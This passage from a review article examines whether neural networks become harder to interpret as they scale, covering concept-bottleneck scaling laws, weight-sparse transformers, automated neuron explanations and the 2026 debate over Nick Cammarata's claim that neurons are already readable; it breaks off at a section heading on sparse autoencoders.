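where e is the value that the measure approaches with unlimited compute. The exponent β determines how fast it gets there. With β = 0.217, for example, ten times the compute closes about 39 percent of the remaining gap, because 10^(−0.217) is about 0.61. All four measures improved with compute in both designs.

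| Measure | β, next-token models | β, diffusion models | Forecast for 8B model from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Measured in 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.385 | 0.054 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 0.279 | 0.217 | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.212 | 0.134 | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
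| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 0.099 | 0.349 | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The exponents are rough estimates because the fits explain between half and three quarters of the variation among models, and the data are often insufficient to determine e precisely, which affects the estimate of β. For alignment, the fitted limit is 5.0 in next-token models and 3.9 in diffusion models, so the two exponents describe progress towards different limits.

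A second set of fits treated parameters and training tokens separately and explained more of the variation. Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with parameters, and alignment mainly with data. In diffusion models, the exponent for alignment was 0.346 for tokens and 0.022 for parameters. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests this is because a larger model has more room to represent concepts separately, while more data clarifies what each concept means.

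To test the forecasts, Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Three of the four measures were close to both forecasts. The fourth, independence loss, was better than the forecast from compute, but the forecast from parameters and tokens, which fitted the small models better, was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Guide Labs called this result better than predicted, which is true only of the forecast from compute.

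The training run was also less smooth than the fitted curves. Independence loss stayed low until the last third of the main run, when it rose to about 2.7. Guide Labs attributed the rise to changes in the training schedule. They then trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens with a changed recipe, partly to fix this, so the final figure of 1.55 reflects a correction that the small models did not receive.

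If a concept's vector represents what it is labeled as, adding it to the activations should make the model write about that concept. In a test at the end of the main run, this brought out the target concept slightly more strongly than naming it in the prompt, but the text was much worse. On a combined score for relevance and quality, prompting got 1.16 out of 2 and adding the vector got 1.02. About a third of less common concepts never became active at any strength the researchers tried. To address this, they added a dedicated steering phase to later training.

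The readable design seems to have only small drawbacks at this size. The module accounts for about 4 percent of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the model's average benchmark score is within roughly 10 percent of the scores of similarly sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the computation inside the layers understandable too. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons or use one neuron in many unrelated computations.

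The researchers measured interpretability by the size of the circuit a model needs for a simple task. They used 20 tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest set of nodes that could do the task with every other node frozen at its average activation. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The remaining nodes had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 percent. The researchers then counted the non-zero weights connecting these nodes and took the geometric mean over the 20 tasks.

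Circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed the nodes in a circuit and left everything else intact, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

At a fixed total size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same eased this trade-off, improving predictions and shrinking circuits. The same number of connections was spread over more neurons, so each neuron had fewer. Developers don't normally scale networks this way, since doubling the width of a dense model roughly quadruples the number of weights in each matrix. The result fits the superposition account, but it doesn't show that ordinary scaling has the same effect.

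Small circuits can still be hard to understand, so Gao and colleagues worked through three by hand, taking about a day on each. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type forward to the point where the string should close.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake, and it did. Long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence of understanding than a low connection count, but the researchers had chosen these three circuits because they looked simple.

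Circuit size also leaves out everything the chosen task doesn't use. The main components of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and other components that the simplified account omits have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues thought it would be hard to trace this circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also expected circuits for complex behaviour in more capable models to be extremely large, and said such behaviour might have no simple description.

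*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), a follow-up to this work, examined single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models, including a Pythia model with 70 million parameters.

The main obstacle to using sparse models more widely is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and don't expect such models ever to match the strongest dense ones.

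They therefore also tried to explain a dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned translations between the two models' activations at every layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened a string and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model in both tests had only four layers.

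## Automated explanations of single neurons in language models

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel could score millions of image neurons because a formula replaced the human judges. In 2023, OpenAI tried to automate the explanations as well. GPT-4, its strongest model at the time, wrote an explanation of every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a second run of GPT-4 tested each explanation. Across models of different sizes, explanations of neurons in larger models scored much worse. Two other studies from that period, one with human raters and one with probes, found no such decline.

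### How the explanation score works

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave three models separate roles. The subject model is the one under study, the explainer model writes the explanations, and the simulator model tests them. The method has three steps:

1. The researchers run the subject model on 50,000 text excerpts and find the 20 that activate a neuron most strongly.
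2. The explainer reads excerpts from this set, with the neuron's activation on each token as a number from 0 to 10, and writes a short explanation such as "days of the week".
3. The simulator reads the explanation and some excerpts without their activations, and predicts the activation on each token.

The explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. If aᵢ is the actual activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

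score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²).

Suppose a neuron responds strongly to "Friday" and weakly to "Paris", but the explanation is just "days of the week":

| Token | We | met | on | Friday | in | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 2 and 1, the numerator is 36, and the two sums in the denominator are 56 and 30. The score is therefore 36/√1,680, or about 0.88. Guessing 6 instead of 8 doesn't lower the score, because a correlation doesn't depend on overall scale. Missing "Paris" lowers it, and if both words had activated the neuron equally, the score would be only 0.63. But on the shorter sentence "We met on Friday", the same incomplete explanation scores a perfect 1, because the sentence contains no word that the explanation misses.

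The choice of text matters a great deal because most neurons are rarely active, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their lecture notes *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues also reported scores on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts.

They also used a more demanding measure, the ablation score. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model was running, and measured the change in the model's next-token predictions, D₁. They also measured the change when they used the neuron's average activation instead, D₂. The ablation score is 1 − D₁/D₂, so it is 1 if the simulated activations leave the predictions intact and 0 if they work no better than the average. Because the score took a lot of computation, the researchers mostly used the correlation, which they found to be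 a reasonable proxy.

Most explanations scored poorly. In layer 10, the average score on the mixed excerpts was 0.147. According to OpenAI's article of the same title, more than 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8, but most of those neurons were "not very interesting".

### What happened as each model grew

Bills and colleagues varied the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model. Larger explainers scored higher, but scores improved slowly, and even GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did. Larger simulators made better predictions, but still not as good as people's. Explanations of neurons in larger subject models scored lower, and Atkinson and Feucht write that the scores "plummet".

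The results for explainers and simulators make the result for subject models harder to interpret. If a better explainer can raise the score of a neuron that hasn't changed, a low score may reflect the limits of GPT-4 as much as the neuron. GPT-4 was also always explaining a different model, which can be a disadvantage. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that, after some training, models explained themselves better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable.

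### Human ratings from one layer to 64

A year before OpenAI's study, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, studied neurons in models of five sizes, the largest with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters. Some of the researchers rated the neurons without knowing which model each one came from. For each neuron, they looked at about 20 excerpts in which it was strongly active, and had one or two minutes to find a single rule or category that explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In ordinary transformers, they succeeded for about 35 percent of neurons in models of up to 40 layers and 33 percent in the 64-layer model.

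The experiment was mainly a test of a new design, which replaces the usual non-linear step in an MLP layer with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x).

Here softmax turns the list x into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest entries getting most of the total. A signal concentrated in one neuron, such as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, such as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). This encourages the network to give a feature its own neuron. The share of neurons that raters could interpret rose to about 60 percent in models of up to 40 layers but was only 42 percent at 64 layers.

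The drop at 64 layers in the new design resembles OpenAI's trend, but the flat result for ordinary models does not. Each model's figure comes from only 60 neurons, which gives a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The two tests also differ in difficulty, because a rater could pass a neuron after recognising a common theme, whereas a simulator has to predict which tokens activate it and how strongly.

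Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in their measure. Further experiments suggested that a neuron whose strongest activations have a single theme may still respond more weakly to other things. The new design may have encouraged this, because it needed an extra normalisation step to match the performance of ordinary models. That step can enlarge small activations, which may still have represented some features.

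### Looking for neurons that match known features

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) worked in the opposite direction, starting with more than 100 features, such as whether a text is in French or in the programming language Go, and looking for neurons that detect them. They used linear probes restricted to k neurons and reduced k from 256 to 1 to see how few neurons were enough to detect a feature. They did this in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using the best layer in each.

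On average, features needed fewer neurons in larger models, which would seem to make them easier to find. Features for programming languages and facts about people became concentrated in fewer neurons as models grew, but those for parts of speech and compound words barely changed. For some simple properties of text, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues suggested that larger models sometimes split a feature into more specific ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capitals, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting in online text. A probe for capitals would then need several neurons in the large model, even if each was easy to interpret.

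These results are compatible with falling explanation scores because the two studies sampled different neurons. OpenAI tried to explain every neuron, so its averages include neurons with no simple description. Gurnee and colleagues started with concepts that people already have and searched for the neuron that best matched each one. Their largest model has about 524,000 neurons and their smallest about 12,000, so the best match could improve with size even if the typical neuron became no clearer.

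Individual neurons also mattered less in the largest model. Switching off one neuron that detects French raised the prediction error on French text by 8 percent in the smallest model, but by only 0.2 percent in the largest. A single such neuron therefore explains much less of what the largest model does with French.

### Why larger models might score worse

OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because later layers are harder to explain. Scores did fall with depth in GPT-2 XL, and larger models usually have more layers. Many neurons near the end of a network help to produce the output, and the method ignores this effect. For example, Elhage and colleagues found a late neuron that is active on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, as in "stragglers". A simulator given only the explanation that the neuron responds to "st" would probably predict activations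 on many unrelated words.

Finer features could also lower the scores. In larger models, Elhage and colleagues saw a neuron for hexadecimal text split into neurons for particular characters, such as a "3" in hexadecimal. Such a neuron is still easy to describe, but the explanation "hexadecimal text" would score badly. A careful reader could understand these neurons as well as before, but with more effort.

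The focus on top activations doesn't by itself explain the decline, since it applied to models of every size, but it can make neurons look clearer than they are. In the smallest Pythia model, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that responds to parts of many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors" and "International Coven". But when they searched 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 examples that activated it most strongly were German words beginning with "Schönhe". An explainer given only those examples would probably describe it as a neuron for German words, and a simulator test on similar examples would support that description.

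The most worrying possibility is that neurons really do become more polysemantic. Bills and colleagues did find that neurons were often a poor unit to explain. They started with random directions in layer 10, then repeatedly wrote an explanation for each direction and adjusted the direction to fit it better. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This search selects for directions that are easy to explain, so its results are little guide to typical ones, but the layer clearly contained describable properties that its neurons did not isolate.

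That is evidence of polysemanticity in one model, but it doesn't show that polysemanticity increases with size. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that superposition was strongest in the first quarter of the layers, which doesn't fit well with later layers having the lowest explanation scores. The features they tested also tended to be more concentrated in larger models, though they could test only features they had thought of. Finer features and the limits of GPT-4 seem at least as likely to have caused much of the decline.

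### High scores for wrong explanations

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether high-scoring explanations were true. The researchers sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. For each one, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large body of text for anything that activated the neuron and checked whether it fitted the explanation.

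Only 64 percent of the examples that should have activated a neuron, according to its explanation, did so, and the explanations covered only 50 percent of the examples that did activate it. One neuron was explained as detecting days of the week, but it was active on "Wednesday" and not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so some of the activations that the explanations missed may have been weak. That does not explain the cases in which an expected word did not activate the neuron at all.

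They also showed how the explanation score could miss such errors. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, so the mistake can show up only if a random excerpt contains "2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 percent. Among the 300 explanations, a higher score did not predict greater accuracy (the correlation was −0.1).

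In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the explanations identified neurons that influence the model's answers. In one task, GPT-2 XL completes "The capital of Canada is" with "Ottawa". If a group of neurons represents the location, replacing their activations with those from a prompt about France should change the answer to "Paris". On most tasks, neurons chosen using their explanations worked no better than neurons chosen at random. Neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked far better, so the model did have influential neurons that the explanations failed to identify.

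Huang and colleagues also found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer. This is a weaker objection, because a network can spread a computation over many neurons that are each easy to understand. Huang and colleagues concluded that neurons are not the best unit for explaining what a model does. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*.

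### Better explanations from a better pipeline

The following year, the interpretability group Transluce applied the method to a larger model. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters. For each neuron, they had an explainer model write 25 candidate descriptions. They kept the one that allowed a small simulator, which they had trained for this task, to best predict the neuron's activations on other excerpts. They described strong positive and negative activations separately because neurons in this model can have both.

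Choi and colleagues compared the automated descriptions with ones that a human expert wrote for 100 neurons. The expert spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron and could revise a description after seeing its score. The automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. Because the trained simulator might give higher scores to the kind of description it was trained on, they repeated the comparison with a general-purpose 70-billion-parameter model as the simulator. The automated descriptions still scored higher, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34.

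The whole project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. At the expert's pace, writing one description for every neuron would have taken about 27,500 hours.

Scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 of the 32-layer model and then rose again, so later layers are not always harder to explain. Choi and colleagues answered only part of the criticism, because they still tested descriptions mostly on strongly activating text and did not describe how neurons affect the model's decisions. Some supposed "bible" neurons were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues also warned that a trained simulator could learn to use patterns in the descriptions that people would not understand.

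### Comparing scores across model sizes

Changing the simulator alone lowered the score from 0.61 to 0.38. That drop is larger than the average score in OpenAI's study, which Choi and colleagues give as 0.151. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about the effect of scale by comparing the two projects' headline figures, and the same is true of the feature scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested.

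Bills and colleagues avoided this problem by applying one method to several subject models. Their result is good evidence that short explanations from GPT-4, a 2023 model, predicted less of the average neuron's behaviour as subject models grew. But it doesn't distinguish neurons that have no simple meaning from neurons whose meaning GPT-4 failed to find, and only the first kind would make the network's parts harder for anyone to understand. Transluce studied only one subject model, so its better descriptions don't show whether the decline would disappear with a better explainer.

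High scores also need caution, because they don't always depend on anything a model has learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined SAE features from Pythia models of many sizes. In many settings, trained models and models with random weights got similar scores on common automated metrics. A study of scale could include a randomised copy of each model as a baseline, to check how much of any difference in scores comes from training.

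## The 2026 dispute over whether neurons were readable all along

Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project in which GPT-4 explained neurons. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. In October 2026, when he was at the AI startup Goodfire, he published a 26,000-word essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argued that he and much of the field had misread the early evidence, and that most neurons in modern networks can be understood as they are. He calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, small networks are no more tangled than large ones, but they draw coarser distinctions. As networks grow, individual neurons would stay readable, and there would be more of them.

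### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

The neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars was the field's best-known example of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网's account of the essay, lists other things that activate it, including foxes' pointed faces and a fireboat's spreading jets. Round things, such as balls and wheels, push its activation in the negative direction.

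Cammarata blames the tools of the time for the mistake. Researchers used to adjust a picture's pixels step by step to make it activate a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1's training data contained so many cats and dogs that this procedure tended to add whiskers and fur even to pictures for neurons that detected something else. His newer method keeps the network's activations for the generated picture close to those that real photographs produce. It also looks for whatever makes the neuron's activation most negative, which helps to identify what the neuron distinguishes.

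Cammarata has also withdrawn the example that introduced superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car detector in InceptionV1 that fed into a set of apparent dog neurons. They concluded that the network was storing the car feature across those neurons so that later neurons could read it out. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical, as both dogs and cars can. He knows of no other published circuit that stores a feature across unrelated neurons and later reads it out.

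A sufficiently abstract description can fit almost any set of pictures after the fact. The V-shape explanation is better because it makes predictions about new images, including which ones should have the opposite effect. But correcting two famous examples doesn't show how common superposition is in the rest of the network.

The new reading may also help explain a conflict with earlier measurements. 雷峰网 reports that Cammarata's team could read more than 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer of modern designs such as ConvNeXt. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel had found ConvNeXt-B no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. But their participants had to match photographs by eye, which is hard if the neuron detects a shape found in both foxes and fireboats.

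### Coarser neurons in smaller networks

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network that runs short of neurons combines unrelated features, because they rarely interfere. Cammarata's account is that it combines related ones, so a small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger network might have a separate neuron for each.

Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements developed by other researchers to help deep layers learn. In the last layer, the share of neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original network to 99 to 100 percent in the improved one, which had the same size and training data. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable, though the smaller ones had coarser neurons.

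He also tried to force superposition to appear by cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network from scratch, according to 雷峰网. The network has no residual stream, so information about the image cannot bypass the narrow layer. All ten neurons were still readable. One neuron for curves and loops replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others covered various kinds of circle.

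This fits Cammarata's account, but it is a weaker test of superposition than it looks. Elhage and colleagues' toy network overlapped its features only when they were rare. Curves appear in nearly every photograph, so the superposition hypothesis doesn't clearly predict that features in this layer would overlap. Squeezing a layer whose features are mostly rare, as in a language model, would be a better test.

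Cammarata attributes most neurons that still look polysemantic to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from what it already detects to something closely related, and then from there to something else. For example, one neuron in a language model at first detected the letters "iy". It later came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think the combination was arbitrary. When Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 in its original design, its deep layers were still messy, but the least legible neurons he followed had also extended from what they already detected to related things.

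A neuron with a sensible history may still lack a short description. 雷峰网 illustrates the idea with a neuron that first responds to yellow rapeseed flowers and eventually to broccoli, by way of yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields. Each step makes sense, but a person who wants to predict the neuron's behavior still has to learn everything it ended up responding to. Whether such a neuron is readable depends on how many related things may count as one concept.

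### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Neurons in many recent language models can have strong positive or negative activations, so Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, about 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

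These percentages depend on whether weaker activations are counted. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. The researchers' tools also made some neurons appear to have additional, unrelated functions. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have several until the team noticed that it was often detecting that "boat" came next. Their tool had missed this because it only looked at earlier text. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97 percent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he considered only strong activations. He doesn't put much weight on any single score, and says he kept one in the essay because early reviewers felt they lacked a reference point without it.

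By contrast, in a 2023 Anthropic study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. But the models, tools and criteria have all changed since then. Applying the new tools and criteria to GPT-2 XL, the model the 1.7 percent figure describes, would show how much of the improvement comes from the models.

### Testing descriptions in one larger model

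Goodfire published a more technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in November. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router chooses which blocks of neurons, called experts, process each token.

The researchers first tested how many activations matter. On each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. This raised the model's loss, which measures its error in predicting the next token, by only 2.9 percent. Neurons had most of their influence when their activations were above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This helps the case for readability, because weak activations are the hardest to describe.

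However, the same average rise in loss can come from very different errors. If a model's loss were 2, a rise of 2.9 percent would be 0.058 per token. That could mean slightly worse predictions everywhere, or a rise of 5.8 on one token in 100 and none on the rest, which would make the correct token about 330 times less likely there. Someone looking for rare dangerous behaviour would need to know which had happened.

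Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, and grouped similar patterns into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for example, is mainly about Colorado but has a rare "Tornado" mode. The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

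Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

| Test of the description | Point of comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model uses it to predict whether the neuron will be active in a passage | Random text | 95% accuracy |
| A model uses it to simulate strong activations token by token, to make up for switching off the neuron | The most damage that could be repaired | 73% of that damage repaired |
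| A model uses it to write text that activates the neuron | The strongest activation found in 10 billion tokens of text | Stronger activations than any in that text |

The prediction test is the easiest to pass. Even the wrong description "American states" would distinguish passages about Colorado from random text fairly well, because few random passages mention any state. Huang and colleagues had criticised the 2023 explanation scores for missing this kind of error. A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test, because the timing and strength of the activations have to be about right. The simulation test also measures the effect on the model's predictions, but only where activations are strong. Passing the writing test shows that a description identifies something that drives the neuron. The description could still miss a second mode, because an agent could write extremely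 Colorado-like text without learning about "Tornado".

It is also unclear how well the results apply to dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used probes to look for known concepts in dense and mixture-of-experts models. In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron was often enough to detect a concept almost perfectly, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. Cammarata, by contrast, found the two kinds of model roughly similar in his audits.

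Some of the apparent advantage may come from the router. The forum post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by inneratom-ai reports that an expert's neurons stand out as selective only on text that the router has assigned to that expert. When inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead, neurons in two such models looked almost as selective. Much of the clarity in those models therefore came from sorting the input. inneratom-ai did not run this check on Goodfire's model, where routing depends much less on what the token is.

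### What a neuron adds to the output

All these descriptions start mainly from what activates a neuron. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, looked instead at what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron only adds multiples of one fixed vector, so its contribution points in that vector's direction when the activation is positive and in the opposite direction when it is negative.

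One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The prompts have little in common, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Transluce's automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to translate the neurons' vectors into words. In at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. But a neuron that never does this could still have more than one function, since it could add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative. And even if a neuron's output is simple, explaining why it was active still requires explaining its inputs.

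Shone and Dunlap found that facts were spread over many neurons. They usually had to change many of them before the model got a fact wrong, though those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This partly answers the objection of Huang and colleagues about single neurons, but explaining even one response still means reading many neurons.

Neurons also proved useful without further training. In a second post, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons could also steer a model's behaviour about as well as methods that require training.

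Superposition could still occur elsewhere in a network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that transformers compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in their neurons. She writes that the stream needs compression much more, and that overlaps everywhere would create too much interference. This would reconcile Cammarata's claims with Liu and colleagues' evidence of strong superposition, which came from the directions of tokens in the residual stream. Linsefors adds that a network with enough spare capacity would not need superposition at all.

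### More neurons to read in larger models

Even if Cammarata is right about single neurons, a larger model could be harder to understand because each prediction may depend on more of them, as inneratom-ai's counts suggest. The counts cover 23 open models, 17 dense and six mixture-of-experts, with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. inneratom-ai allowed each model the same 2.9 percent rise in loss, a figure taken from Goodfire.

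The number of neurons needed rose with size in all four dense families:

| Family | Sizes compared | Growth in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Growth in neurons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 100× | 14,000 and 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 23× | 31,000 and 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 7× | 45,000 and 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 4× | 121,000 and 170,000 | 1.4× |

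In Gemma 3, the total number of neurons grew from about 36,900 to 1.33 million, a factor of 36.2. The share needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, or 0.567 of its earlier value, so the number needed grew by a factor of about 20.5 (36.2 × 0.567).

A larger share of neurons can be readable in the large model even though more of them remain unexplained. Suppose that people cannot make sense of half the neurons that the small model needs on a token, which leaves 7,000 unexplained. The large model would leave fewer only if people understood all but 2.4 percent of the neurons it needs. Cammarata's figure of 2 to 4 percent for Qwen3-32B would leave about 5,700 to 11,400 unexplained. At the upper end of that range, the readable share could rise from 50 to 96 percent and researchers would still face more unexplained neurons on every token.

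Understanding a model through its readable neurons also takes effort. At one second each, reading the descriptions of all the neurons needed for a single token would take just under four hours for the small model and more than three days for the large one.

These counts probably overstate the work of explaining any one answer. They come from neurons that inneratom-ai selected by activation strength, many of which may have little to do with the question. Researchers can also choose neurons by their effect on one output, and Arora and colleagues found that circuits traced this way were as sparse as those built from SAE features. Several neurons may also have the same function, so that one explanation covers them all.

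The budget may also exaggerate the increase. Larger models have a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller absolute amount, and they may need more neurons to meet the budget.

The post also qualifies Goodfire's figure of 7.8 percent of active neurons, which covers only the chosen experts. Tigges and colleagues left untouched a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, their rule keeps about 18 percent of the active neurons. By ranking all the active neurons together, inneratom-ai could stay within the same budget while keeping 12 percent.

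inneratom-ai's authors are little known, and this was their first post on LessWrong, so the study needs replication more than most. But the counts are easy for others to check because the models are open. They plan to test Cammarata's 90 percent claim next, by labelling neurons themselves.

### The objections, and what Cammarata concedes

Landymore (2026) reports in *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised Cammarata's essay and that a prominent OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history".

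Goodfire has a commercial interest in that reception. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with the company about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Cammarata also co-authored the companion paper, so it isn't an independent check on his essay. Shone and Dunlap's study is more independent of Goodfire, though it tests a somewhat different claim.

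The news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) relays several objections that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. He said this before the companion paper came out. Given that paper, "hunch" is too harsh a word for the claims about Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, but most of the wider argument still rests on Cammarata's own audits and case studies.

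Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His estimate and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be right, because Cammarata is describing how readable the individual parts are, while Hilton is describing how much of the whole model researchers understand. ARC also has a very strict standard for understanding, which is to derive a network's accuracy from its weights. Putting a label such as "Colorado" on every neuron would fall far short of that.

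Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture of interpretability much. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a forum reply to both Goodfire publications, praised them but pointed out that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures. Even so, testingthewaters expected at least some of the work to transfer.

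Cammarata has conceded that some readers took his claims too far and that he is not offering a full solution. He also considers it an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. If they matter a great deal, scale is a bigger problem than counts of single neurons suggest. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the number of neurons needed per token rises about 20-fold, but the number of possible pairs among them rises more than 400-fold.

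## Features found by sparse autoencoders in small and large models

Researchers can use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to look for meaningful combinations of neurons. Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer model in 2023 and to a commercial model in 2024, and found far more abstract features in the commercial model. But the size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features it finds, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the models.

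### How an SAE works

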